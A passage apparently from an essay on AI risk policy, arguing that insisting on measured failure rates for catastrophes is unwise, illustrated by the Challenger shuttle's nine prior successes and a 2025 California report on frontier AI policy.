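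More severe harm raises both sides of the inequality, because it also makes false assurance worse. Whether anyone can learn from the first failure matters more. A company can restore most deleted files and count them, so waiting a year for better figures does little harm if it keeps logs. It can't reverse and count catastrophes in the same way. Casper and colleagues recall that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth. Nine successes are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 28 per cent, but they helped engineers feel safe enough to neglect the warnings.

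*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts modelling, simulations and adversarial tests as evidence, as well as observed harms. None of these can establish a rate for an event that has never happened, but anyone who insists on a measured rate for a catastrophe would have to wait until several had happened.
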